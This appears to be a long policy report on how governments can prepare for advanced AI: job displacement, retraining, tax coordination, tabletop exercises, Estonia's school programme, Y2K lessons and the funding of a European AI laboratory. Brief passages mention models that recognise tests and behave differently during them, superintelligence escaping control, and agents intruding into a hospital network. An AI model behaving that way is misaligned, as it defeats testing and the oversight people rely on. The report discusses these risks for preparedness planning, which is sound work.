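The invented example is a stress test rather than a forecast, because no exporter has yet lost half of its call-centre work to AI. ETV Bharat's *Press 1 For A Human* (2026) cites a count by Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer support, in which AI alone resolves 9 per cent of support conversations and people and AI share another 76 per cent. In Cape Town, outsourcing companies added more than 11,400 jobs last year, but the work has become harder. Concentrix, a large operator, now trains new staff there for eight weeks instead of three, according to iAfrica's *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder,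 Not Just Fewer*.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement in the United States in August 2026, but its employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI had widened to 19 per cent. Weaker hiring explains most of the gap, and the lab does not claim to have shown that AI caused it. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva (2026) also sees no apparent effect on the job market so far, but adds that employers' demand has fallen by about 10 per cent in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. A country can therefore lose future wages and tax revenue without mass layoffs if employers hire fewer school leavers and graduates.

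### Watching the labour market together

Governments need to know how much work AI has displaced, and where, before they can divide the cost. The IMF workshop's participants wanted to track AI use and its effects on jobs across countries in close to real time. They did not settle who would run or pay for such a system.

AI companies have some of the most useful data, because they can see what people use their models for before the effects appear in employment statistics. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the work tasks they involve. It later began giving grants to outside economists. In September 2025, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of how people use ChatGPT, based on about 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI also released GDPval, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. The companies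 have an interest in what this research shows, but they also pay for it and choose which data to release.

Usage data cannot show whether anyone lost a job. If more people use Claude to answer customers' complaints, their employers may have dismissed staff, stopped hiring or answered more complaints. Researchers need payroll or tax records to tell which happened. Stanford economists used American payroll data, and many governments hold comparable records.

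A joint scheme could require AI developers to report AI use by country and occupation in a standard format. National statistics offices would compare these reports with their payroll records. Governments would pay for the analysis and would probably need a law or a contract to make developers report. The work would cost little compared with unemployment benefits. A small country could use the results even if it had too few workers in an occupation to detect a trend on its own.

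The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, already supplies some of the research. Its June 2026 review, as described in The Straits Times, found that large-scale job displacement remained limited. According to an ILO working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but they include many of the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people find secure work. A ministry that tracked only total employment could miss losses in these jobs.

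### Paying for retraining

The Philippine IT-BPM industry runs several training schemes with government agencies that are free for employees, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines IT-BPM Targets $50 Billion Revenue by 2028 With AI-Enabled Digital Workforce* (2026). By September 2026, one scheme had reached 25,500 learners at 24 companies, about 1.3 per cent of the industry's workforce. It had secured more than 100 million pesos for training, which averages roughly 4,000 pesos per learner.

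The industry measures training by the number of learners, which does not show whether the training worked. Punongbayan asks what workers should retrain for, and would judge schemes by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. Participants in the IMF's workshop warned that a course is a poor investment if AI is also shrinking the occupation it leads to.

Foreign clients who save money by using AI have no duty to contribute to the cost of the disruption. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund shows how countries can share such costs. Since 2007 it has helped EU workers after mass redundancies, and redundancies caused by automation now qualify. A national government applies, usually after at least 200 workers lose their jobs. If the European Parliament and the member governments approve, the fund pays most of the cost of training and job-search help, and the applicant pays the rest.

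This model has two limits when applied to AI disruption. It responds to redundancies, but the clearest sign of disruption so far is weaker hiring of young people. It also depends on a budget that EU members already share. The Philippines and the United States have no common budget, and American taxpayers may not want to fund retraining in Manila while Congress considers bringing call centres home.

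The World Bank could help finance training in poorer countries. It made employment its main theme in October 2026, as 1.2 billion young people approach working age, according to Bangkokbiznews' *World bank-IMF ชู ‘จ้างงาน’ วาระโลก หนุนพลัง AI พลิกโฉมเศรษฐกิจโลก* (2026). It also promotes "Small AI", affordable tools for everyday devices. These might make farmers or clinics more productive, but would not by themselves replace a lost export industry.

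### Coordinating taxes

IMF economists Hebous and Klemm (2026) advise against taxing AI itself. *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* argues that such a tax would be inefficient and that people would ultimately bear the cost. They would rather tax rents, the profits a company makes beyond those needed to attract investment. In the invented country, a tax on AI bought by local call centres would also make those centres more expensive than foreign rivals. If the call centres' clients bought the AI directly, the country would have nothing to tax.

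Barhoumi and colleagues report that higher taxes on company profits would only partly make up for lost wage taxes, because companies can move capital and countries compete to attract it. Cooperation between countries would limit that competition. Each parliament would still have to pass the higher taxes, and shareholders, customers and employees would share the burden.

The OECD has led the main attempt at such cooperation. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan with two parts. The first would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals with customers there, even if those companies had no local office. This part needed a treaty that in practice had to include the United States, but the US government rejected the deal in January 2025. The second part was a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits. Dozens of countries adopted it, but in June 2025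 the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules.

Even if fully implemented, the first part would have done little for a country that exports call-centre work. It gave taxing rights to the countries where a company's customers are, and the customers for AI that replaced call centres would be the foreign companies that used to hire them. A rule that compensated the exporting country would have to divide tax according to where the work used to be done, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

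### Sharing AI profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. The agreement would specify who distributed the money. The Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on such ideas, helped design the IMF's workshop exercise. The Millennium Project's proposed UN convention has no formula for sharing AI's benefits.

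This kind of promise is easiest to get early, when the company gives up nothing it already has. But it may pay out too late, because a developer that spends its income on data centres could disrupt several industries before it reports a large profit. Most of the gains could also go to its customers, as in the invented example.

A country can get part of the profits of foreign companies by buying their shares, which doesn't require an agreement with other countries. Norway's government invests its oil income in companies around the world and spends part of the return. The hypothetical country would need a fund of 3,750 million, earning 4 per cent a year, to replace the 150 million it loses annually. Few poorer countries have such savings, and AI shares are a risky investment. Georgieva warns that a severe fall in the value of AI companies could spread losses around the world.

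The IMF already pools some economic risk between countries. Its members fund it, and those with larger economies generally have more votes. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* says it offers research, policy advice and help for officials on AI, and Georgieva says it also offers financial support "when necessary". A loan could help the invented country pay for imports while it developed new exports. If the call-centre work never returned and nothing replaced it, the country would have a smaller economy and a debt to repay.

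### Rapid displacement or slow adoption

Economists disagree about how much of this help countries will need, and how soon. Korinek, who organised the July statement and is on leave at Anthropic, says societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years with AI. Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" at the IMF's annual meetings, according to The Irish Times' *A slow-moving tsunami* (2026). But in a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists in June 2026, eight expected no net effect on jobs, five expected losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

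Countries can disagree about how many jobs AI will displace, and how soon, even if they agree about what it will be able to do. Participants in the IMF's workshop compared two scenarios in which AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In the first, regulation, poor infrastructure and public resistance slowed its adoption. In the second, companies adopted it quickly and displaced many workers. Participants expected widespread displacement in both, but more of it, and sooner, in the second.

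The number of workers employers need also depends on customer demand. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour. With that gain, employers would need the same number of workers if customers brought 15 per cent more issues, but about 9 per cent fewer if they brought only 5 per cent more. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI could make labour easier to trade across countries by removing language barriers, which might bring more work to exporters. But software that translates conversations could also let companies manage without foreign-language agents.

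The evidence up to mid-2026 favours the economists who expect slow adoption. Governments can learn less from it about the next few years, because much of it comes from AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. If AI came to resolve most complaints on its own, the calculation based on 15 per cent would no longer apply. The case for rapid displacement rests more on forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, and if governments waited for employment data to confirm those forecasts, they would have little time to respond.

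Shared monitoring makes sense under both views because it is cheap and would show which of them was right. Closing gaps in how digital companies are taxed, which already cost governments revenue, also makes sense under both. Training can help in either case if it leads to jobs that are actually open and governments check what graduates earn. Punongbayan also recommends paid apprenticeships, since AI may remove the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from.

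Governments can prepare income support now and spend most of the money only if they need it. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend payments that can expand quickly and depend less on having had a formal job, so that they would also reach young people who have never had one. A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, is harder to justify before many people lose their jobs. The invented country could build the payment system itself, but would still need 200 million to support its displaced workers for a year. It would be better prepared if it had arranged a reserve or an IMF credit line before its exports fell.

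## How can schools, public services and emergency planners prepare together?

Hospitals need plans to stay open after a cyberattack disables their computers, and teachers need help deciding what homework is for. Payments to displaced workers would not meet these needs. Emergency officials, public service managers and AI companies need to plan for them together, but they seldom do.

### How a crisis exercise works

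In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an imagined crisis to a small group, who discuss what they would do. RAND, the American research institute, runs such games on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the government version, in which someone playing the US National Security Advisor leads the meeting. Players first work out what the crisis means and then choose a response.

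In one game scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support. After six runs, common themes included the need for a credible way to check technical claims and a standard way for government to deal with AI developers. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 27 hours of players' time per game, which even a small government could manage, although someone also has to write the scenario and analyse the discussion.

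RAND also built a scenario for business and civil society. Its *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts combines it with an economic crisis scenario and covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Most lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders, civil society leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. Note-takers filled in a standard template. The researchers then used an AI tool to draw the findings together and checked its output.

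Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than unemployment systems or retraining schemes could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist government oversight. The researchers recommend emergency spending that legislators approve in advance and that starts when job losses pass a set threshold. They also want governments to write playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention.

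These findings are informed opinions about what a government would need. Two hours of discussion cannot show whether a playbook would work, and a former official may not know whom to contact at the ministry today. The evidence is also slightly weaker than the number of games suggests. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games too, and it includes the same business and civil society scenario, so some games probably count towards both totals.

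The most useful results for emergency planners come from seven games about unrest, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on what it calls societal warfare. In the games, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, or to tell whether a cyber intrusion was part of a larger attack, in time to respond. State and local officials might face the trouble first and lack clear communication with federal agencies. Players also found that the United States and its allies lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together.

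### The Canadian workshop

CIGI held a workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry staff. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The organisers sent out a background paper beforehand, and participants split into groups to discuss different scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI had barely improved. In others, superintelligence was under the control of rival companies or states, a single country, or nobody.

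The group that discussed uncontrolled superintelligence expected events to move faster than officials could make decisions. It considered destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. Its more practical suggestions were isolated computer networks, stockpiles and systems that work without computers. Even the group that discussed a stall in AI progress wanted security services and companies to share more information.

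CIGI's paper lists "no regrets" actions separately from "necessary bets", policies that matter mainly in one particular scenario. The first list includes incident monitoring, protocols for a coordinated emergency response, and copies of essential knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The second includes international limits on how much of society AI may run and the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people could control it. The paper argues that governments may need to start on both lists now, rather than cautiously carrying out the first and only drafting the second, because the costs are modest compared with the risks. This argument is much harder to accept for a worldwide ban, which would need the agreement of competing governments, than for backup copies of medical records.

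Several participants said that people from such different backgrounds had never discussed these questions together. Introducing them to each other may be the most dependable benefit of an exercise, since an official who has met a company's head of security will find it easier to call that person at night.

AI companies also hold rehearsals. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

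According to the report, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. A water utility would benefit more from knowing how to reach the developer, what the developer could switch off, and how soon. A joint exercise would show whether the utility and the developer have this information.

### What a hospital or school can do before an emergency

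Hospitals, schools and councils can prepare without waiting for a national plan. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises to work out what organisations outside central government could do under existing law. They suggest four basic steps for smaller users of AI: make a named executive responsible for AI, list every use of it, sort the uses by risk, and write procedures that let a person override the system where the consequences are serious.

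A hospital that lists its uses of AI might find that it relies on AI to summarise patients' notes, schedule operations and flag urgent scans. Staff could do without the summaries for a day, but losing the scan tool could delay treatment for a stroke if the hospital had stopped training people to sort scans by hand. The list would show managers which skills staff need to keep practising. Participants at CIGI's workshop raised the same danger on a larger scale, warning that people may forget how to do work they have automated completely.

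Cibralic and colleagues expect more from frontier developers and cloud providers, including separate teams for AI risk and formal ways to escalate problems. Large purchasers can encourage this by putting safety criteria in their contracts. An education ministry that buys for every school can ask for much more than a small school, which has little bargaining power.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has made such an agreement for nearly all its upper secondary schools. President Alar Karis announced the programme, AI Leap, in February 2025. The president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and the founders of the technology companies Skype and Wise helped start it, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network. The state and private backers share the cost, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. Tiger Leap, the 1990s programme that brought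 computers and the internet to Estonian schools, inspired AI Leap.

The organisers negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. They planned the first phase for 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and their 4,700 teachers, according to AI Leap's timetable. Teachers began receiving support in August 2025, before most pupils had the app, through training courses and a group in each school where they could learn from one another. Another 10,000 pupils were due to join in autumn 2026, and the programme has since expanded into vocational education.

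Estonian officials thought a ban on chatbots would be impractical because pupils already used them for homework. They worked with OpenAI and Google on versions that guide pupils with questions instead of giving them the answer, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*. The programme's main app runs on ChatGPT Edu, which the ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted together, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Kairit Tammets, who leads a related research project, said in Research in Estonia's *To change how students think, start with the teachers* (2025) that schools were moving from factual knowledge towards reasoned thinking.

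Schools join voluntarily, and pupils' conversations do not train OpenAI's model. Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that 99 per cent of upper secondary schools had joined in the first year. She said primary schools would wait for an impact study because younger children were not yet expected to have the necessary critical thinking skills (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

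Fewer pupils have used the app than those figures suggest. It became available to all of them in late January 2026, and 7,700 had activated an account by March, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. Just under half of those used it each week, or fewer than one in five of the 20,000 pupils in the programme. Two months is a short trial, but staff at one school had expected low use. Its technology lead told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that ChatGPT Edu was worse than ordinary ChatGPT at some tasks, such as making images, and that most pupils wanted to keep the programs they already used.

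Apolitical's case study gives no results for learning, which were due from the programme's trial later in 2026. Learning gains will be hard to measure because 99 per cent of schools are taking part, leaving few others for comparison, and pupils who choose to use the app every week may be keener students anyway. *Student Engagement with AI Tools in Learning* (2025) provides a baseline for pupils' habits. Researchers at Tallinn University surveyed 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12 in 2024, before the programme began, about how they used AI and what they thought of it. A repeat survey could show whether those habits had changed, but not whether pupils had learned more.

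Iceland chose a narrower approach. In November 2025 its education ministry and Anthropic announced a national pilot in which several hundred teachers could use Claude to plan lessons and adapt materials, with training and support. Such a pilot is easier to stop if it goes badly, and it doesn't expose pupils to an untested tool. But it does little about pupils' use of chatbots at home, which was Estonia's stated reason for acting.

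Both agreements introduce today's chatbots, so neither prepares schools for AGI itself. However, Estonia has gained a network of trained teachers in almost every upper secondary school and a team that can change the software they use. If a much more capable model made the current exams pointless, the ministry could reach those teachers within days, but it would still have to decide how to replace the exams.

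### What Y2K coordination achieved

Governments have cooperated worldwide on a technical threat before. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated bills, pensions or maintenance dates. The fault became known as Y2K. In December 1998, Y2K officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations and called for a body to help them work together. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington early in 1999 with money from the World Bank. Its director was Bruce McConnell, a former official at the White House budget office.

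The centre had a small staff, had no power over any government and did not repair computers. Each country named a coordinator, and the centre put the coordinators in touch with one another. It encouraged neighbouring countries to meet in regional groups, because a power failure or a closed port could affect all of them. It also worked with international industries, such as aviation and telecommunications, and helped countries plan how to keep essential services running if repairs failed. On the night itself, coordinators reported the condition of their main services on a shared website. New Zealand reached midnight many hours before Europe and the Americas, so its reports gave the others some warning. The centre closed in March 2000.

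Companies were reluctant to discuss their Y2K faults because customers might sue them. In October 1998 the US Congress passed a law that limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. Participants in CIGI's workshop wanted similar "safe harbour" protection for companies that report AI incidents.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about why. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the centre's costs were tiny by comparison. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or did much less than the United States, and they also had few serious problems. Defenders of the effort reply that late starters benefited from other people's work. Software suppliers had already fixed products they sold everywhere,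 and early testing had shown which equipment could safely be left alone. Some countries also depended less on computers.

Some of the faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. The repairs therefore prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much, and the centre's contribution is even harder to isolate. The success of late starters does support its basic method, because sharing test results cost little and may have saved them a great deal of money.

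Preparation for AGI would be harder to coordinate than it was for Y2K, which had a fixed deadline that finance ministers understood. Forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, so a coordinator might have to keep staff ready through many quiet years and defend the spending to critics. Engineers also knew what the Y2K fault was, so they could search for it and report what share of their systems they had repaired. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AGI, because nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong. Tests may also be less reliable for AI, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Governments could still copy the national coordinators, regional groups and shared status reports used for Y2K, since none of these depends on a date or a known fault.

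### What a joint emergency plan would have to settle

RAND's research overview, *Planning and Preparedness*, concludes that governments must develop tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Three decisions in particular would be hard to improvise.

The players in RAND's unrest games could not identify the attacker in time, so a plan shouldn't require proof of who or what caused the trouble before an emergency can be declared. It could rely on effects that officials can observe, such as several banks being unable to make payments for four hours, or on a developer's confirmation that it has lost control of an AI agent. One named official, with deputies for nights and holidays, could then declare an emergency for a day or two. The cabinet would have to approve any extension, and parliament any long one. The limit should be short because a false alarm could close businesses needlessly,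 and a government might be tempted to keep powers it found convenient. Local officials would also need to know what they could do before the national government responded.

Neighbouring countries would probably not let one another declare emergencies on their behalf. They could agree that when one declares an emergency, the others must join a call within an hour, and each will then decide for itself.

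**Whom companies must call.** Suppose a developer in one country discovers that its agents have entered a hospital network in another. It might call its own government, the hospital, the hospital's government or its own lawyers. A plan should name one office in each country that answers calls at any hour, and each developer should give that office the name of someone with authority to shut a model down. The Strategic Foresight Group proposed a 72-hour deadline, which would be reasonable for a written report but far too long for the first call. That call need only cover which systems are affected, what the agents can still reach, and what the company has switched off. Legal protection for prompt, honest reports would make lawyers less likely to delay the call.

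A small state may have no AI developer within its borders and no legal power over the one involved in an incident. It could write the developer's duty to call into its contracts for public services, or negotiate it with neighbours that use the same supplier. Hospitals and utilities should have the same phone number, since they may notice the damage before the developer does.

To decide which services to restore first, planners need to know what each one depends on. Hospitals need electricity and water, water pumps need electricity, and card payments need both electricity and a working network. A sensible order would be to restore power and emergency communications first, then water and hospitals, then payments. Technicians who repair networks may also need access to a strong AI model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to find the flaws.

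Planners also need to know which services an emergency shutdown would disrupt. A CIGI paper discusses isolating a data centre, or even shutting down the internet, to contain a superintelligence that had escaped control. A hospital whose records were in that data centre would lose access to them during the emergency, so it should keep printed copies of essential information and practise using them. Schools should be part of the plan because other services depend on them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, England kept schools open for the children of nurses, police officers and other essential workers, because many of those parents could not have gone to work otherwise.

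## How is a joint public-private institution set up and paid for?

A joint laboratory needs a legal owner, staff contracts and members who keep paying for years, while an emergency plan can work with little more than agreed rules and phone numbers. The newest European example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The seven countries want to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They have announced a structure but have not yet settled most of the terms.

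### A consortium that owns a laboratory

The states first have to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, a legal form that the EU introduced in 2022 for joint digital projects. At least three EU countries must apply, and the Commission must approve the application. An EDIC is a legal person, so it can sign contracts and own shares. If it runs into debt, its members are normally liable only for what they have contributed. The members sit in an assembly that adopts the budget and appoints a director.

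EFAI's consortium will pool computing capacity from the member states and the EU, and other states will be able to join. It will also be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which is the laboratory itself. The company will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. Each country still has to complete its national procedures before joining the consortium.

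Having two bodies makes sense because they do different jobs. Governments own or co-own the supercomputers and answer to taxpayers for them, so they need a public body where they can agree on how to share them. A company can usually hire faster than a ministry and offer salaries outside the civil service scale. The split also gives scientists some protection from political pressure, since a minister who wants money for a local university would have to persuade the laboratory's managers. The strength of that protection depends on the company's articles, because a sole shareholder can normally replace the board.

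An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who also sits on the UN's scientific panel. Poland's Piotr Sankowski, who directs the IDEAS research institute, is also a member, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

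The organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then they have to set up the consortium and the company, appoint a director and reserve time on the computers. If AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the laboratory may still be recruiting.

EFAI's founders want it to research models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, as well as learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science. They chose work that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from the market for many investors. This research could eventually give Europe its own technology and so improve its access to AI. The announced topics do not include testing other developers' models for danger, and the laboratory will not support displaced workers, train teachers or run emergency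 exercises, so a government that joins EFAI will still have to pay for its other preparations.

### What the partners have offered

The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Much of this will not be money, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it "initial funding". Private partners have committed about €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and help from engineers. The two founding partners named so far are AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Super Express attributes the whole commitment to these two companies, whereas Libnanews describes them as among the founders. The communiqué does not give each company's share.

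The cash share limits how many researchers the laboratory can employ, because it cannot pay salaries in computing time. The commitment averages €160 million a year. If a quarter of that were cash, the €40 million would pay for 200 researchers at an assumed cost of €200,000 each. If three quarters were cash, the laboratory could employ 600. The best AI researchers cost far more than €200,000, so the actual numbers could be much smaller.

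Eight other companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and Siemens, pledged at the same Paris summit to work together on projects such as chip design centres and computing capacity (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). That pledge is separate from the €800 million for EFAI.

The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers, but they have not promised a sum of money. A GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour.

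The response to the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", its largest computing sites, suggests why governments might prefer to give time on computers they already own. The EU asked governments to commit to buying computing power from these sites, worth at least as much as the EU's own funding. Only 18 of the 27 pledged anything, about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for this. Nine months later, the Dutch prime minister co-chaired the summit that launched EFAI. Time on an existing computer is easier to offer because the government has already paid for the machine.

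Unless the states buy more processors, every hour of computing time they give to EFAI is an hour that a university or public agency cannot use.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The offer of 100 million processor-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night for a year. OpenAI expected to have well over a million AI chips running by the end of 2025, so this is roughly 1 per cent of that number. The offer is large for academic research, but a competitive frontier model would need far more.

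The figure of 11,400 is enough only if the processors never stop. If maintenance and gaps between jobs left them idle a fifth of the time, the states would need about 14,300 to deliver the same hours. The figure also leaves out differences in speed. A new processor can do several times as much work in an hour as a five-year-old one, so an agreement that counts only hours would let a state meet its obligation with its oldest machines.

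The location of the processors matters even more, because training one large model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which usually means putting them on the same site. Seven countries with about 1,600 processors each could run many medium-sized experiments at once, but would struggle to combine their processors for a big one. The launch document doesn't list the sites or each state's share of the computing hours.

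The laboratory might also want to use its computing hours in bursts. It could use a year's allowance in about six weeks by running 100,000 processors at once, if any member had a machine that large. But if national users kept priority, the laboratory might be able to run only at night and on weekends. None of these calculations includes the cost of storing data or of the engineers who keep a large training run going.

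It is also unclear how the organisers value the GPU-hours. At an assumed commercial price of €2 each, 500 million GPU-hours over five years would be worth €1 billion, more than the companies' commitment. But the announced total exceeds that commitment by only about €200 million, which would put each hour at about 40 cents. The organisers may have used a lower price, or left out some or all of the hours because the states are still studying them.

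### How CERN divides costs and votes

European governments have shared the costs of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, since 1954. Its founding convention bases each member's contribution on that country's average net national income over three recent years. The members' council revises these shares every three years. It can also cap any country's share and reduce the contribution of a country in special circumstances. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total.

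The table applies a similar rule to EFAI's 100 million hours. It uses each country's approximate GDP in 2024, which is simpler than CERN's measure but overstates Luxembourg's income. The last column caps each share at an illustrative 25 per cent and divides the excess among the other countries in proportion to their GDP.

| Country | Millions of GPU-hours a year, by size of economy | With a 25 per cent cap |
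|---|---|---|
| Germany | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| France | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Italy | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Netherlands | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| Poland | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Finland | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Luxembourg's 700,000 hours would equal about 80 processors running all year, so a small state could take part at a modest cost. The cap would limit Germany's share to a third of the project, but Italy would then provide almost as much as Germany, although its economy is half the size. With seven members, only six others can make up what a large country doesn't provide.

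Each member country of CERN has one vote, however much it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but the budget needs two thirds. A country that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote. Only the countries that join an optional programme vote on it.

If EFAI copied the simple-majority rule, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland could outvote France, Germany and Italy while providing a fifth of the hours. A two-thirds rule would require five of the seven votes, so the three largest contributors could block a budget together, but Germany could not block one alone.

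CERN has lasted for more than seventy years under these rules and built the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. This is good evidence that countries of very different sizes will keep paying for a shared laboratory when the formula is predictable. The evidence is weaker for AI, because no company was trying to sell what CERN was looking for, and physicists without a collider at home had little choice but to share one. An EFAI member, by contrast, might be tempted to keep its best machines for a national AI company.

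### What went wrong with COVAX

COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world, had to compete with its own members for doses. Gavi, a vaccine alliance, ran it with the World Health Organization and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. The scheme was meant to work like an insurance pool. Nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would succeed, so countries would jointly order many of them and share whichever worked. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries.

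COVAX's rules allowed richer members to also buy directly from manufacturers, and many did. Britain and Canada joined COVAX but ordered several doses per inhabitant through their own contracts. For them COVAX was a backup, while many poorer countries depended on it. COVAX had to wait for donors' money before it could place large orders, and by then manufacturers had promised much of their early production to governments that signed first.

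COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered less than half of that on time, reaching its billionth dose on 15 January 2022. Separate purchases were one reason. Another was that COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted vaccine exports in spring 2021 during a severe outbreak. Other manufacturers were late too. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, many of which would otherwise have waited much longer. It worked better for delivering aid than for joint purchasing among equals.

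Donations in kind can expire before anyone uses them. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated Covid-19 vaccine doses, mostly because they were too close to their expiry date. Donated computing time has the same problem, because unused hours can't be saved for later. A laboratory that received a large block of hours in its first month, before it had hired anyone, would waste them.

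### What a founding agreement has to settle

**Members.** The founders have to decide who can join and what latecomers pay. Countries have a reason to wait until others have taken the early risk, so joining later should not be cheaper. CERN lets countries start as associate members, which pay less and have no vote in the council. Similarly, EU law lets a member state that contributes nothing to an EDIC be an observer without a vote. Countries outside the EU can take part if the consortium's statutes allow it. Seven founders can probably agree faster than 27 governments, but they have fewer computers to share.

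EFAI's members could set their contributions with a formula like CERN's, which would save them from renegotiating every year. They would also need a common unit for computing time, in which an hour on a new processor could count for more than an hour on an old one. The rules could require states to offer part of their time in large blocks at one site. Some contributions should be cash, because the laboratory needs to pay salaries and the states have so far offered only machine time. A small state without a supercomputer may be able to contribute only cash or seconded engineers. EU law accepts non-financial contributions to an EDIC, so such a state could still earn a vote by seconding engineers.

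The agreement should also cover members that buy or build separately. France and Germany will not give up their national AI programmes, so a ban would be unrealistic. COVAX suggests a more modest rule that each member must deliver its promised hours before offering spare capacity on the same machines to anyone else. Members could then run as many national projects as they liked without putting the laboratory last.

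Giving each country one vote favours small states, while allocating votes in proportion to contributions would let France and Germany together decide everything. The founders could combine the two systems by requiring a majority of members that together provide at least half of the contributions. Under the shares in the table, the four smallest contributors could not impose a decision on the other three, as they could with one vote per country, and the three largest would need at least one partner. This rule suits decisions about the budget and the choice of director. Members should probably not vote on individual experiments, because researchers would then have to lobby seven governments.

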